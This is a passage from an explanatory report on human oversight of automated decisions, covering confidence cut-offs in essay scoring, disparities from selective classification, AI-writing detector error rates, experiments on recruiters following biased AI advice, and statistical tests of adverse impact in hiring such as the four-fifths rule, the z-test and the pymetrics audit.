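They then tried a range of confidence cut-offs on human-marked answers and kept one that met a reliability target. Across three collections, the system graded 35% to 65% of the answers automatically with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with human graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.35 lower on the answers the system would have sent to teachers, so the system was picking out answers it graded badly.

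The 35% to 65% can't be compared directly with the 11% to 20% that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found, because a kappa of 0.80 is a different target from a 5% error rate and Vasquez Ferrer's models were not trained on the exams. The cut-off is also uncertain. Raikote and colleagues had 260 answers for calibration in one collection, from a university data mining course. If a cut-off accepts 130 of them and 6 of the grades are wrong, the observed error rate is 4.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

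The system then trains on the teachers' corrections and recalibrates its confidence on the answers it accepted from the current exam. In a live exam nobody would have marked those answers, so a school would need to check a random sample of them for the recalibration.

### Fixed and batch-relative cut-offs

Suppose Tomás's testing agency sets its confidence cut-off at 0.80 because 15% of last year's essays fell below that level and the agency has enough human scorers to review 15%. This year the state uses a new kind of prompt. The essays look less like the ones in the training data, so confidence drops and 40% of the essays fall below 0.80. The review queue nearly triples, which is expensive, but the increase is also a sign that something has changed.

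The agency could avoid the expense by ranking each day's essays and sending the 15% with the lowest confidence to humans. This batch-relative rule keeps the amount of human work constant, but in the new year the cutoff might be 0.62. The quarter of essays with confidence between 0.62 and 0.80 would then keep the engine's score, though last year a human would have read them. The share of flagged essays would stay at 15% even if the engine became useless, so the agency cannot use it to detect a general decline.

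A batch-relative rule also makes a student's treatment depend on the other essays in the batch. An essay with a confidence of 0.70 goes to a human reader on a day when the engine's confidence in the other essays is high, but not on a day when it is low. The agency can limit the damage by recording the cutoff each day and having someone check it. A drop from 0.80 to 0.62 is the same warning sign as a longer review queue under a fixed cutoff.

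A fixed cut-off gives a warning only if the model's confidence falls when cases become unfamiliar. Raikote and colleagues note that graders become less accurate on new question types and marking schemes. A model that reports 0.99 confidence in its wrong grades may continue to do so. The review queue would then stay short while errors increased, and the agency would have to rely on its random check sample to find them. The queue can also grow for harmless reasons, such as students writing longer essays that the engine scores correctly but with less confidence.

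A fixed cut-off is still the better choice for an exam, but the agency needs a plan for the extra work. If the rules don't specify whether to hire more scorers or delay the results, a manager facing a deadline will probably lower the cut-off.

### Groups that the model serves badly

Routing can raise a system's average accuracy and still leave it less accurate for one group. Suppose an engine correctly scores 900 of 1,000 essays by native English speakers and 60 of 100 by students still learning English. The agency then accepts the engine's score only when its confidence is high.

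| | Native speakers | English learners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine scores every essay | 900 of 1,000 right (90%) | 60 of 100 right (60%) | 87% |
| Engine scores only confident cases | 850 of 870 right (98%) | 30 of 50 right (60%) | 96% |

Overall accuracy rises by nine points, but the gap between native speakers and learners grows from 30 points to 38. Low confidence is a good sign of an error for native speakers but not for learners, because the engine's error rate for learners is the same at high and low confidence.

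Jones and colleagues described this effect in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They call it an insidious failure because the system appears to work well when judged only by its average. Routing worked better for models that were equally accurate for all groups before routing. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) adds that a model's accuracy without routing strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. As a remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that aims for good performance on the group where the model does worst.

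They looked only at the cases that the model decided itself, so their result doesn't cover what happens once humans decide the rest. If human scorers got every routed essay in the example right, 98% of native speakers and 80% of learners would end up with a correct score. The gap would be 18 points, smaller than before routing. But learners would be ten times as likely as native speakers to get a wrong score, up from four times before routing. Half of the learners would also have to wait for a human, compared with 13% of the native speakers. An agency should therefore check both final accuracy and the share of cases routed for each group. To measure accuracy, it needs human marks for some of the confident cases too.

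### Flags for cheating and AI writing

Proctoring software and AI-writing detectors also send cases to human reviewers, but they select the cases that look like cheating instead of the uncertain ones. Even if these tools are fairly accurate, most of the people they flag may be innocent.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 exams involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest exams. It will flag 90 exams correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 15% of its 585 flags will be right. That percentage depends heavily on how common cheating is.

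| Share of exams with cheating | Honest exams wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

A human reviewer helps less than one might hope. Suppose a proctor watches all 585 recordings in the first row and judges 90% of the cheats and 90% of the honest students correctly. She upholds 81 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so 38% of the students she finds guilty are innocent. This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The share is higher if the same behavior, such as a student's habit of looking away from the screen, misleads both.

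Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism and AI writing, publishes error figures and a 20% cut-off for its AI detector. The detector estimates what share of a document is AI-written, so a score of 20% does not mean a 20% chance that the student cheated. K-12 Dive reported in 2023 that Turnitin had found more false positives among documents scoring below 20%, without disclosing how many more, and would mark these documents with an asterisk. Since 8 July 2024 the software has also not highlighted any text in them, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide.

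In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, puts the false-positive rate at less than 1% for documents at or above the cut-off and around 4% for single sentences. Turnitin checked the document figure on 800,000 papers written before GPT, as she explained in THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). These papers are a sensible test because nobody could have used GPT to write them, but they don't show how the detector treats students who write differently today. Turnitin also counts a false positive only when the flagged text is fully human-written, so the rate excludes a student who used AI for one paragraph and gets a score of 90%.

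A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one in every 100 human-written papers, not that one in every 100 flags is wrong. In its guidance, the University of Liverpool confuses the two by telling staff that "1 out of every 100 claims of AI usage are likely to be false". By 14 May 2023, Turnitin had processed 38.5 million submissions, and 9.6% of them, or about 3.7 million, scored above 20%. On Liverpool's reading, 37,000 of those flags were wrong. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, the number could be as high as 385,000, or about one flag in ten.

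One in ten is an average over all those schools and colleges. In a class where only 1% of students use AI, about half of the flags would be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1%, as the second row of the table shows. A teacher therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right without some idea of how common AI use is among her own students. Chechitelli advises teachers to use the score to start a conversation with the student, and the figures don't justify relying on it for more than that.

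### Whether reviewers correct the machine

All these arrangements depend on the human noticing when the machine is wrong, as do many legal requirements for human oversight. Two large experiments on hiring tested whether people do notice, and in both, people adopted the bias in the AI recommendations they were supposed to check.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited adults online in the United States and analysed the choices of 528 of them in 1,526 hiring scenarios. The scenarios covered eight well-paid and eight poorly paid occupations. In each one, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him, since that suggested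 inattention.

Every participant first chose without AI. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated these recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, they always chose two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often most of the candidates chosen for the well-paid jobs were White.

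| Recommendations | Scenarios in which White candidates were the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-White candidates | 25% |
| Severely in favour of non-White candidates | 9% |

Under moderate bias, participants chose White candidates at almost exactly the rate at which the AI recommended them. The difference was significant only under severe bias, and even then it was small. The 90% figure is a share of scenarios, not candidates, and means that about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others got an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without AI, the ratio was about 1.

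The recommendations influenced even participants who rated their quality as poor. In this group, the probability of favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs was 45 percentage points lower with recommendations severely biased towards non-White candidates than without AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but most participants had little or none.

The experiment's design probably made it easy to follow the AI. When four candidates are equally good and time is short, a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them, and the bias is visible only across many choices, as it was at Ruth's employer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether people would accept a recommendation to hire someone obviously worse.

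*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The team first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game about repaying a loan. In 2023 they asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between pairs of these people, 12 times each, as if hiring or lending. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

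About a third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" model that left both characteristics out. Participants saw how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

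These professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations. The AI's bias still affected their choices. Those who decided without the AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians, despite the warning.

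The two experiments can't show why the Americans followed the AI so much more closely, because they also differed in time limit, participants' occupations, pay and how the advice appeared on the screen, any of which could have contributed. The European professionals disagreed with the AI very often, partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred, so frequent disagreement with a system doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are correcting its bias.

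### What helps reviewers

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before they looked at résumés. The test measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs by about 13%. This is weak evidence for such training because none of the comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant, although the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job. The effect also didn't depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have shifted people's choices in general without making them better at resisting a biased system.

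Changing the hiring model had a clearer effect in the European experiment. Removing gender and nationality from its inputs reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions but not nationality bias, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 85%. An employer that knows its model is biased should therefore correct the model first and not rely on recruiters to compensate.

In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that an employer's instructions matter at least as much as a recruiter's good intentions. Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations give reviewers this guidance and feedback, check overrides for bias and monitor final outcomes, but they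 did not test these proposals.

Reviewers could also decide before they see the machine's result, as the human scorer did with Tomás's essay. The American participants' results support this, because they treated the groups equally when they had no AI advice. But the European professionals who decided alone had their own preferences, and a reviewer without the model's advice also loses whatever is useful in it. An employer could record the recruiter's own judgement first, then show her the score and let her change her mind. Neither experiment tried this, but the recorded changes would at least show the employer how strongly the score influences its recruiters, and in whose favour.

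## Limits on group differences in hiring outcomes

At Ruth's employer, 40% of the women and 55% of the men had advanced, a gap that became visible only when the monitor compared the totals. An employer that wants to set a limit on such a gap has to decide how to measure it, which decisions to count together and how many applicants it needs for a meaningful result.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule applies whichever group has the lower rate, so an employer that advanced 40% of men and 55% of women would breach it.

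Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the figure of 0.8 to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971 to advise on testing. The commission published its guidelines in October 1972. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies took over the figure in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They described it as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

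The 0.8 limit has no special statistical basis, and 0.75 or 0.85 would be just as easy to defend. It has nevertheless spread beyond its original purpose into the software toolkits that developers use to measure fairness (Watkins and Chen, 2024). The EEOC moved to withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), but the 0.8 limit will probably outlast the guidelines.

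### The two-sample z-test

The impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A ratio of 0.75 could come from a handful of decisions, where one more or one fewer changes everything, or from thousands. The two-sample z-test compares the gap between two selection rates with the gaps that chance alone tends to produce. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, then

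z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces when both groups have the same prospects. In that case, a z of 1.96 or more in either direction occurs 5% of the time, and people call such a gap statistically significant. The 5% cutoff is a convention, like the four-fifths threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2024) note in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that courts have also used 10% and 1%, which correspond to a z of 1.64 and 2.58.

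At Ruth's employer, 285 of 600 applicants advanced, so p is 0.475. The typical chance gap is 4.1 percentage points, and the actual gap of 15 points gives a z of 3.7. The employer therefore fails both tests. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the tests don't show whether the model, the choice of cut-off or a difference between the applicants produced it.

### Small and large employers

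The two tests often disagree. The table compares three invented employers.

| Employer | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 of 50 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | 1.1 | breach | no breach |
| Medium | 300 of 500 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 | 2.8 | breach | breach |
| Large | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) | 0.90 | 5.0 | no breach | breach |

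The small employer's result is weak evidence that men and women had different prospects, because a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time even if their prospects were the same. The four-fifths rule also gives frequent false alarms with so few applicants. If 50 men and 20 women each have a 60% chance of advancing, one sex's advancement rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 28% of hiring rounds.

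*Responsible AI*, hiring-software vendor Eightfold's account of how it checks its own models, describes a simple safeguard called the "flip flop" test. The tester moves one selection from the favoured group to the other and checks whether the verdict changes. At the small employer, 29 men and 10 women would then have advanced, raising the ratio from 0.75 to 0.86. At the medium employer, three selections would have to move for the ratio to exceed 0.8.

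Raghavan and Kim give an even smaller example, a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Its ratio is 0.67, which breaches the four-fifths rule, but if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have breached the rule against men instead. A firm that hires five people from two groups of ten can't comply, because three and two is the most even split possible. Raghavan and Kim consider the same ratio clearly more meaningful for a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. It is more meaningful there, but z is only 1.6, so even 200 applicants are too few to make this difference significant at the usual 5% level.

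The z-test uses an approximation that is inaccurate in very small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids this by using the exact probability of each way the same number of selections could be distributed among the applicants. It adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the actual one. For the firm with five hires, that sum includes every possible result, so its 3–2 split is no evidence of a difference.

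At the large employer, the z-test detects a gap that the four-fifths rule does not flag. Eightfold objects that with millions of applications, a difference of one percentage point can be highly statistically significant without mattering to the candidates. Even about 19,200 applicants in each group are enough to make a difference between 50% and 49% statistically significant. Eightfold therefore relies on the four-fifths rule for its largest datasets. By contrast, *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms, notes that when an employer makes a large number of selections, smaller differences may indicate adverse impact, the term in US employment law for a selection rate that is substantially lower for one group.

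The number of people affected supports the EEOC's view. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 120 more women would have advanced at the large employer, 15 more at the medium one and 3 more at the small one. The large employer is the only one of the three that satisfies the four-fifths rule.

A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative than either verdict. It gives, roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data. The usual 95% interval is 0.44 to 1.28 for the small employer, 0.60 to 0.94 for the medium one and 0.86 to 0.94 for the large one. The small employer's data fit anything from a severe disadvantage for women to an advantage. The large employer almost certainly has a gap, and the gap is almost certainly small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The medium employer fails both tests, but its true ratio could still be above 0.8, because failing the z-test is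 only evidence that the true ratio isn't 1.

### Requiring both tests or either

An employer can define a breach as failing both tests or as failing either one. If it requires both, only the medium employer is in breach. Requiring both produces few false alarms, which suits a pause trigger that stops hiring, but it misses serious gaps when few people apply. If 10 of 15 men and 5 of 15 women advance, the women's rate is half the men's, but z is only 1.8. It also misses small but certain gaps at large employers, however many people they affect.

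If failing either test counts as a breach, all three employers are in breach. Small employers would then trigger alarms by chance alone, and very large ones would trigger them with any gap, however small. This definition is acceptable only if an alarm leads to no more than a review.

The four-fifths rule and the z-test set the same limit at only one sample size, which depends on the selection rates. When two equally large groups have selection rates of 60% and 48%, a ratio of exactly 0.8, z reaches 1.96 with about 133 people in each group. When the rates are 10% and 8%, it takes about 1,570 in each group. The four-fifths rule is the stricter test below that size, and the z-test is stricter above it. A selective employer may therefore breach only the four-fifths rule for years, because it never gets enough applicants for z to reach 1.96.

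### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues required both tests when they analysed the recommendations of pymetrics, the vendor whose models score applicants on short games. Their data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The researchers used the standard cut-off of 0.5, and pymetrics could not edit or veto their findings.

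Pymetrics had tried to prevent group differences. Its games contain no overt information about race, and the company aims to remove bias from every model it builds. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of the models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics had also pooled its recommendations across all employers and found no group difference large enough to prompt scrutiny.

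Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all positions. Compared with White applicants, the ratio was 0.90 for Black, 0.91 for Asian and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. They then tested each position separately, comparing every group with the most selected group for that position.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions in breach | In breach after correction for multiple tests |
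|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's summary gives the first figure as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have advanced. The average gap was about 29 percentage points, so these were not borderline cases. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

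After correction, 16.7% of computer and mathematical positions were in breach for Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Fewer than a quarter of the positions in breach accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so an auditor who started with the busiest of these positions would cover most of those applications. Breaches by sex alone were rarer, with 17 positions in breach for women and one for men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions in breach for Black women.

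It is unclear why models that pymetrics designed to be fair turned out this way, because the researchers could not see how the company developed them. One plausible reason is that a vendor can equalise selection rates only on the data it has before launch, and later applicants for a given job may differ from the people in that data. If so, a developer's fairness check can't replace monitoring of the actual applicants.

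### How pooling hides a breach

A vendor can have a ratio of 0.90 across all positions combined and still breach the limit in many individual positions, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the combined figure.

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 for White applicants |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
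| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 for Black applicants |

For job B, the ratio is far below the limit and z is 2.9. For both jobs together, the ratio is well above 0.8 and z is 1.0, so a monitor that pooled the jobs would report no breach under either test. But a Black applicant for job B doesn't benefit from the higher rate in job A, which may be in another city or profession.

Pooling jobs can also produce a breach when no individual job has one. Suppose job A advances 60% of all applicants and job B advances 20%, with no difference between the groups in either. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose job A and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose job B, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. An employer that acted on this ratio would change a model that treats both groups alike instead of examining why the groups apply for different jobs.

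Statisticians often deal with the second problem by comparing people only within each job and then adding up the differences. In that example, the sum is correctly zero. But the method does not solve the first problem. In the table, Black applicants are 5 selections above an equal share in job A and 10 below it in job B. The total of −5 understates the shortfall in job B, which is visible only when each job's figures are reported separately.

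Bommasani and colleagues found that combining positions by occupation was enough to hide nearly all the breaches. The ratio for Black applicants across computer and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just inside the limit, even though 8 of the 48 positions were in breach after correction. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They also note that New York City's official example for its mandatory bias audits appears to merge data from several employers.

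### Which decisions to count together

Separate figures are less reliable because each division leaves fewer people in each group. An employer with 40 openings and 50 applicants for each can't conclude much about any single opening. A reasonable compromise is to combine openings that use the same model and cut-off for the same kind of work, since a fault in the model would affect them all in the same way.

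Testing race and sex separately can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 62 White women and 62 Black men advance, but only 48 Black women and 48 White men do. Men and women then advance at the same rate, and so do Black and White applicants. But Black women advance at 0.77 times the rate of White women, and z for that difference is just above 1.96.

The employer must also choose which stage of the hiring process to measure. If screening software, a test and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61. The final numbers can also be equal despite a difference at one stage. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, and recruiters then hire 20 of each, the same number of men and women are hired, though the software rejected 58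 women and 40 men. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies generally used the final result, which they called the "bottom line", to decide where to focus enforcement. An employer that wants to know whether its software contributes to a difference needs the ratio for the software's stage.

The same difficulty arises with the choice of time period. The 1978 guidelines allow employers to assess adverse impact once a year. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every month, and half of each group advances until a software update at the end of October lowers the women's rate to 35%. Over the full year, the ratio is 0.95 and z is 1.2. For November and December alone, the ratio is 0.70 and z is 3.0. A short window shows a recent change sooner, but it includes fewer applicants, and an employer that tests every month has twelve chances a year of a false alarm.

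### Minimum samples and missing data

Many employers do not test for group differences when there are fewer than a set number of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues followed EEOC guidance and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. A minimum like this keeps employers from declaring a breach based on, say, five hires, but 30 applicants are still far too few to detect anything except very large gaps.

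A position with fewer applicants than the minimum has not passed the test, even if a dashboard shows it in green. Employers can mark such positions as untested and combine their applicants until there are enough to judge. They can also check the application process for obvious faults, such as a question that only one group is likely to fail, since this requires no statistics.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. Positions with too little data dropped out of the count, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated how many positions were in breach and how many people were affected. The effect on the ratios is harder to predict. For instance, if rejected applicants were less willing than successful ones to state their race, the recorded selection rates would be too high.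 If that reluctance also differed between groups, the ratios could be too high or too low.

Some employers that lack data on applicants' race guess it from names and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work with and did not guess. Demographic data may also become scarcer. Besides withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive parts, the EEOC has separately proposed dropping their record-keeping rules. According to the National Law Review, that could help remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data.

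### Testing many positions at once

If no position had a real gap, about 5% of tests would still reach the 1.96 limit by chance, half of them in each direction. About 19 of the 772 tests for a lower selection rate among Black applicants would therefore be false alarms. Because 136 positions breached the limit, most of those gaps must be real, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each position has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same prospects. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is 5% multiplied by its place in the list and divided by the number of tests. An employer with five positions might get these results.

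| Place in the list | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that position and all those above it, which makes three in this case. Without the correction, the analyst would also flag the position with a p-value of 0.045. The correction keeps false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions.

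The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the p-value limit for every position. In the example, the limit would be 0.01, and only one position would remain flagged. With 772 positions, the limit would correspond to a z of about 4.0. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it would miss many real gaps.

The right correction for multiple tests depends on who is using the results. An employer with one position has run one test and has no reason to adjust for the hundreds that the vendor's other clients have run. A vendor deciding which models to rebuild needs the correction more, since it would otherwise spend part of its effort on differences that arose by chance. The same position may therefore breach the employer's limit but be missing from the vendor's corrected list, and both results are valid because they answer different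 questions.

Multiple testing also occurs within a single position, because the impact ratio uses whichever group did best, which isn't known in advance. With four equally large groups and no real differences, the highest and lowest rates differ significantly by the 1.96 standard about 20% of the time. An employer can avoid most of these false positives by choosing the comparison group beforehand, though it may then miss a gap that favours a different group.

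### What equal selection rates leave out

Selection rates don't measure whether the right people advanced. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are suitable, and the software advances 50 of each, so the impact ratio is 1. But the software judges men well and women no better than chance, so 45 of the 50 men it advances are suitable and only 25 of the 50 women. It has rejected 10% of the suitable men and 50% of the suitable women. No limit on selection rates can detect this. A limit on the rate at which suitable applicants are rejected could, but an employer would need to know how the people it rejected would have performed.

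Conversely, if a job requires a nursing licence and a larger share of female than male applicants hold one, an accurate process selects women at a higher rate and may breach the four-fifths rule. US law therefore treats a breach as the start of an inquiry into whether the selection method relates to the job. Establishing this requires a validation study, which checks, for example, whether people with higher scores later do better work. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality or the models' validity, so they could show that the gaps exist but not whether the employers could justify them.

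The ratio also depends on who applies, as the agencies recognised in 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer, and 50 of each advance. A recruiting drive then brings in another 100 women with less experience, of whom 20 advance. The employer now advances 70 women instead of 50, but their selection rate falls to 35% and the ratio to 0.70. An employer with a reputation for turning women away, on the other hand, may attract only unusually strong female applicants and have a high ratio. The monitor can't distinguish these situations unless it also tracks the number of applicants from each group.

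When most applicants pass, the ratio of selection rates can look acceptable even though one group fails much more often. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.84, which is within the limit, but women fail four times as often as men (20% versus 5%). A ratio of failure rates exaggerates tiny differences when almost everyone passes, so there is good reason to record both ratios.

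A vendor's test result is of little use to an employer unless the vendor tested the cut-off that the employer will apply, because a higher cut-off can lower the ratio, as in the earlier example with two normal curves. In one of its methods, Eightfold counts everyone above the median score as selected. If the groups' averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the ratio is 0.85 at the median but 0.67 at an employer that interviews only about the top 6%.

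Finally, comparing groups can't show whether the same individuals are being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average across the data, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% (only about 20 people) were rejected by all ten. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce.

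The researchers then had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants on 495 of its models and got usable results for 939. Each of them was acceptable to at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated applications to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants had chosen, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. The people rejected every time could come from every group in equal proportion, in which case every impact ratio would be 1.

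## Limits on scoring error in school exams

An exam agency can check its scoring engine for errors more easily than an employer can check its hiring software, because a human can mark any essay the engine has scored. Testing companies compare the human and engine scores using three statistics and set a limit on each.

### Exact agreement, kappa and mean difference

Exact agreement is the share of essays that the engine and a human score the same. Suppose both score 100 essays on a scale from 0 to 2.

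| | Engine: 0 | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Human: 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 40 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The scores match on 76 of the 100 essays (24 + 28 + 24), so exact agreement is 76%. This figure includes matches that occur by chance and gives a two-point difference the same weight as a one-point difference.

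Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. It squares each difference, so one point counts as 1 and two points count as 4. The 24 one-point differences in the table add up to 24. If the engine had dealt out the same 100 scores at random, about 48 essays would have differed by one point and 18 by two, a total of 48 + 18 × 4, or 120. Kappa compares the actual total with the random one:

kappa = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

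The standardized mean difference shows whether the engine is stricter or more lenient than humans. It is the average human score minus the average engine score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Both averages in the table are 1, so the difference is 0.

An agency needs all three statistics, as three invented engines show. Humans gave the essays the same scores as in the table above.

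| Engine | One-point errors | Two-point errors | Exact agreement | Kappa | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24, half of them too low | 0 | 76% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Erratic | 12, half of them too low | 12, half of them too low | 76% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Strict | 24, all too low | 0 | 76% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Only kappa exposes the erratic engine, and only the mean difference exposes the strict one.

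*A Framework for the Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the testing organisation ETS, sets out the usual limits. Kappa between the engine and a human scorer should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human scorers. The mean difference between engine and human scores should not exceed 0.15 in either direction.

These limits allow a lot of error. If scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is at the average, an engine that is too strict by 0.15 standard deviations fails 56% of students instead of 50%. On a scale from 0 to 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a kappa of 0.70 means the engine's scores typically differ from the human's by about a point and a half.

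### How Texas scores written answers

Texas has used an automated scoring engine on its state tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. A redesign had added many written answers, and the state estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Education Agency's report on the spring 2024 reading tests describes the system and covers 9.69 million answers to 24 questions. Each grade had two short-answer questions and one essay. Essays earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as spelling and grammar.

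Cambium's engine, trained on human-scored answers from earlier trials, scores every answer. The software then routes some answers to humans, who don't see the engine's score and whose own score is final. In spring 2024, humans scored 28.2% of all answers: 9.6% routed at random, 16.4% because the engine's confidence was low, and about 2% because the answer was unusual, for instance in using words missing from the training data.

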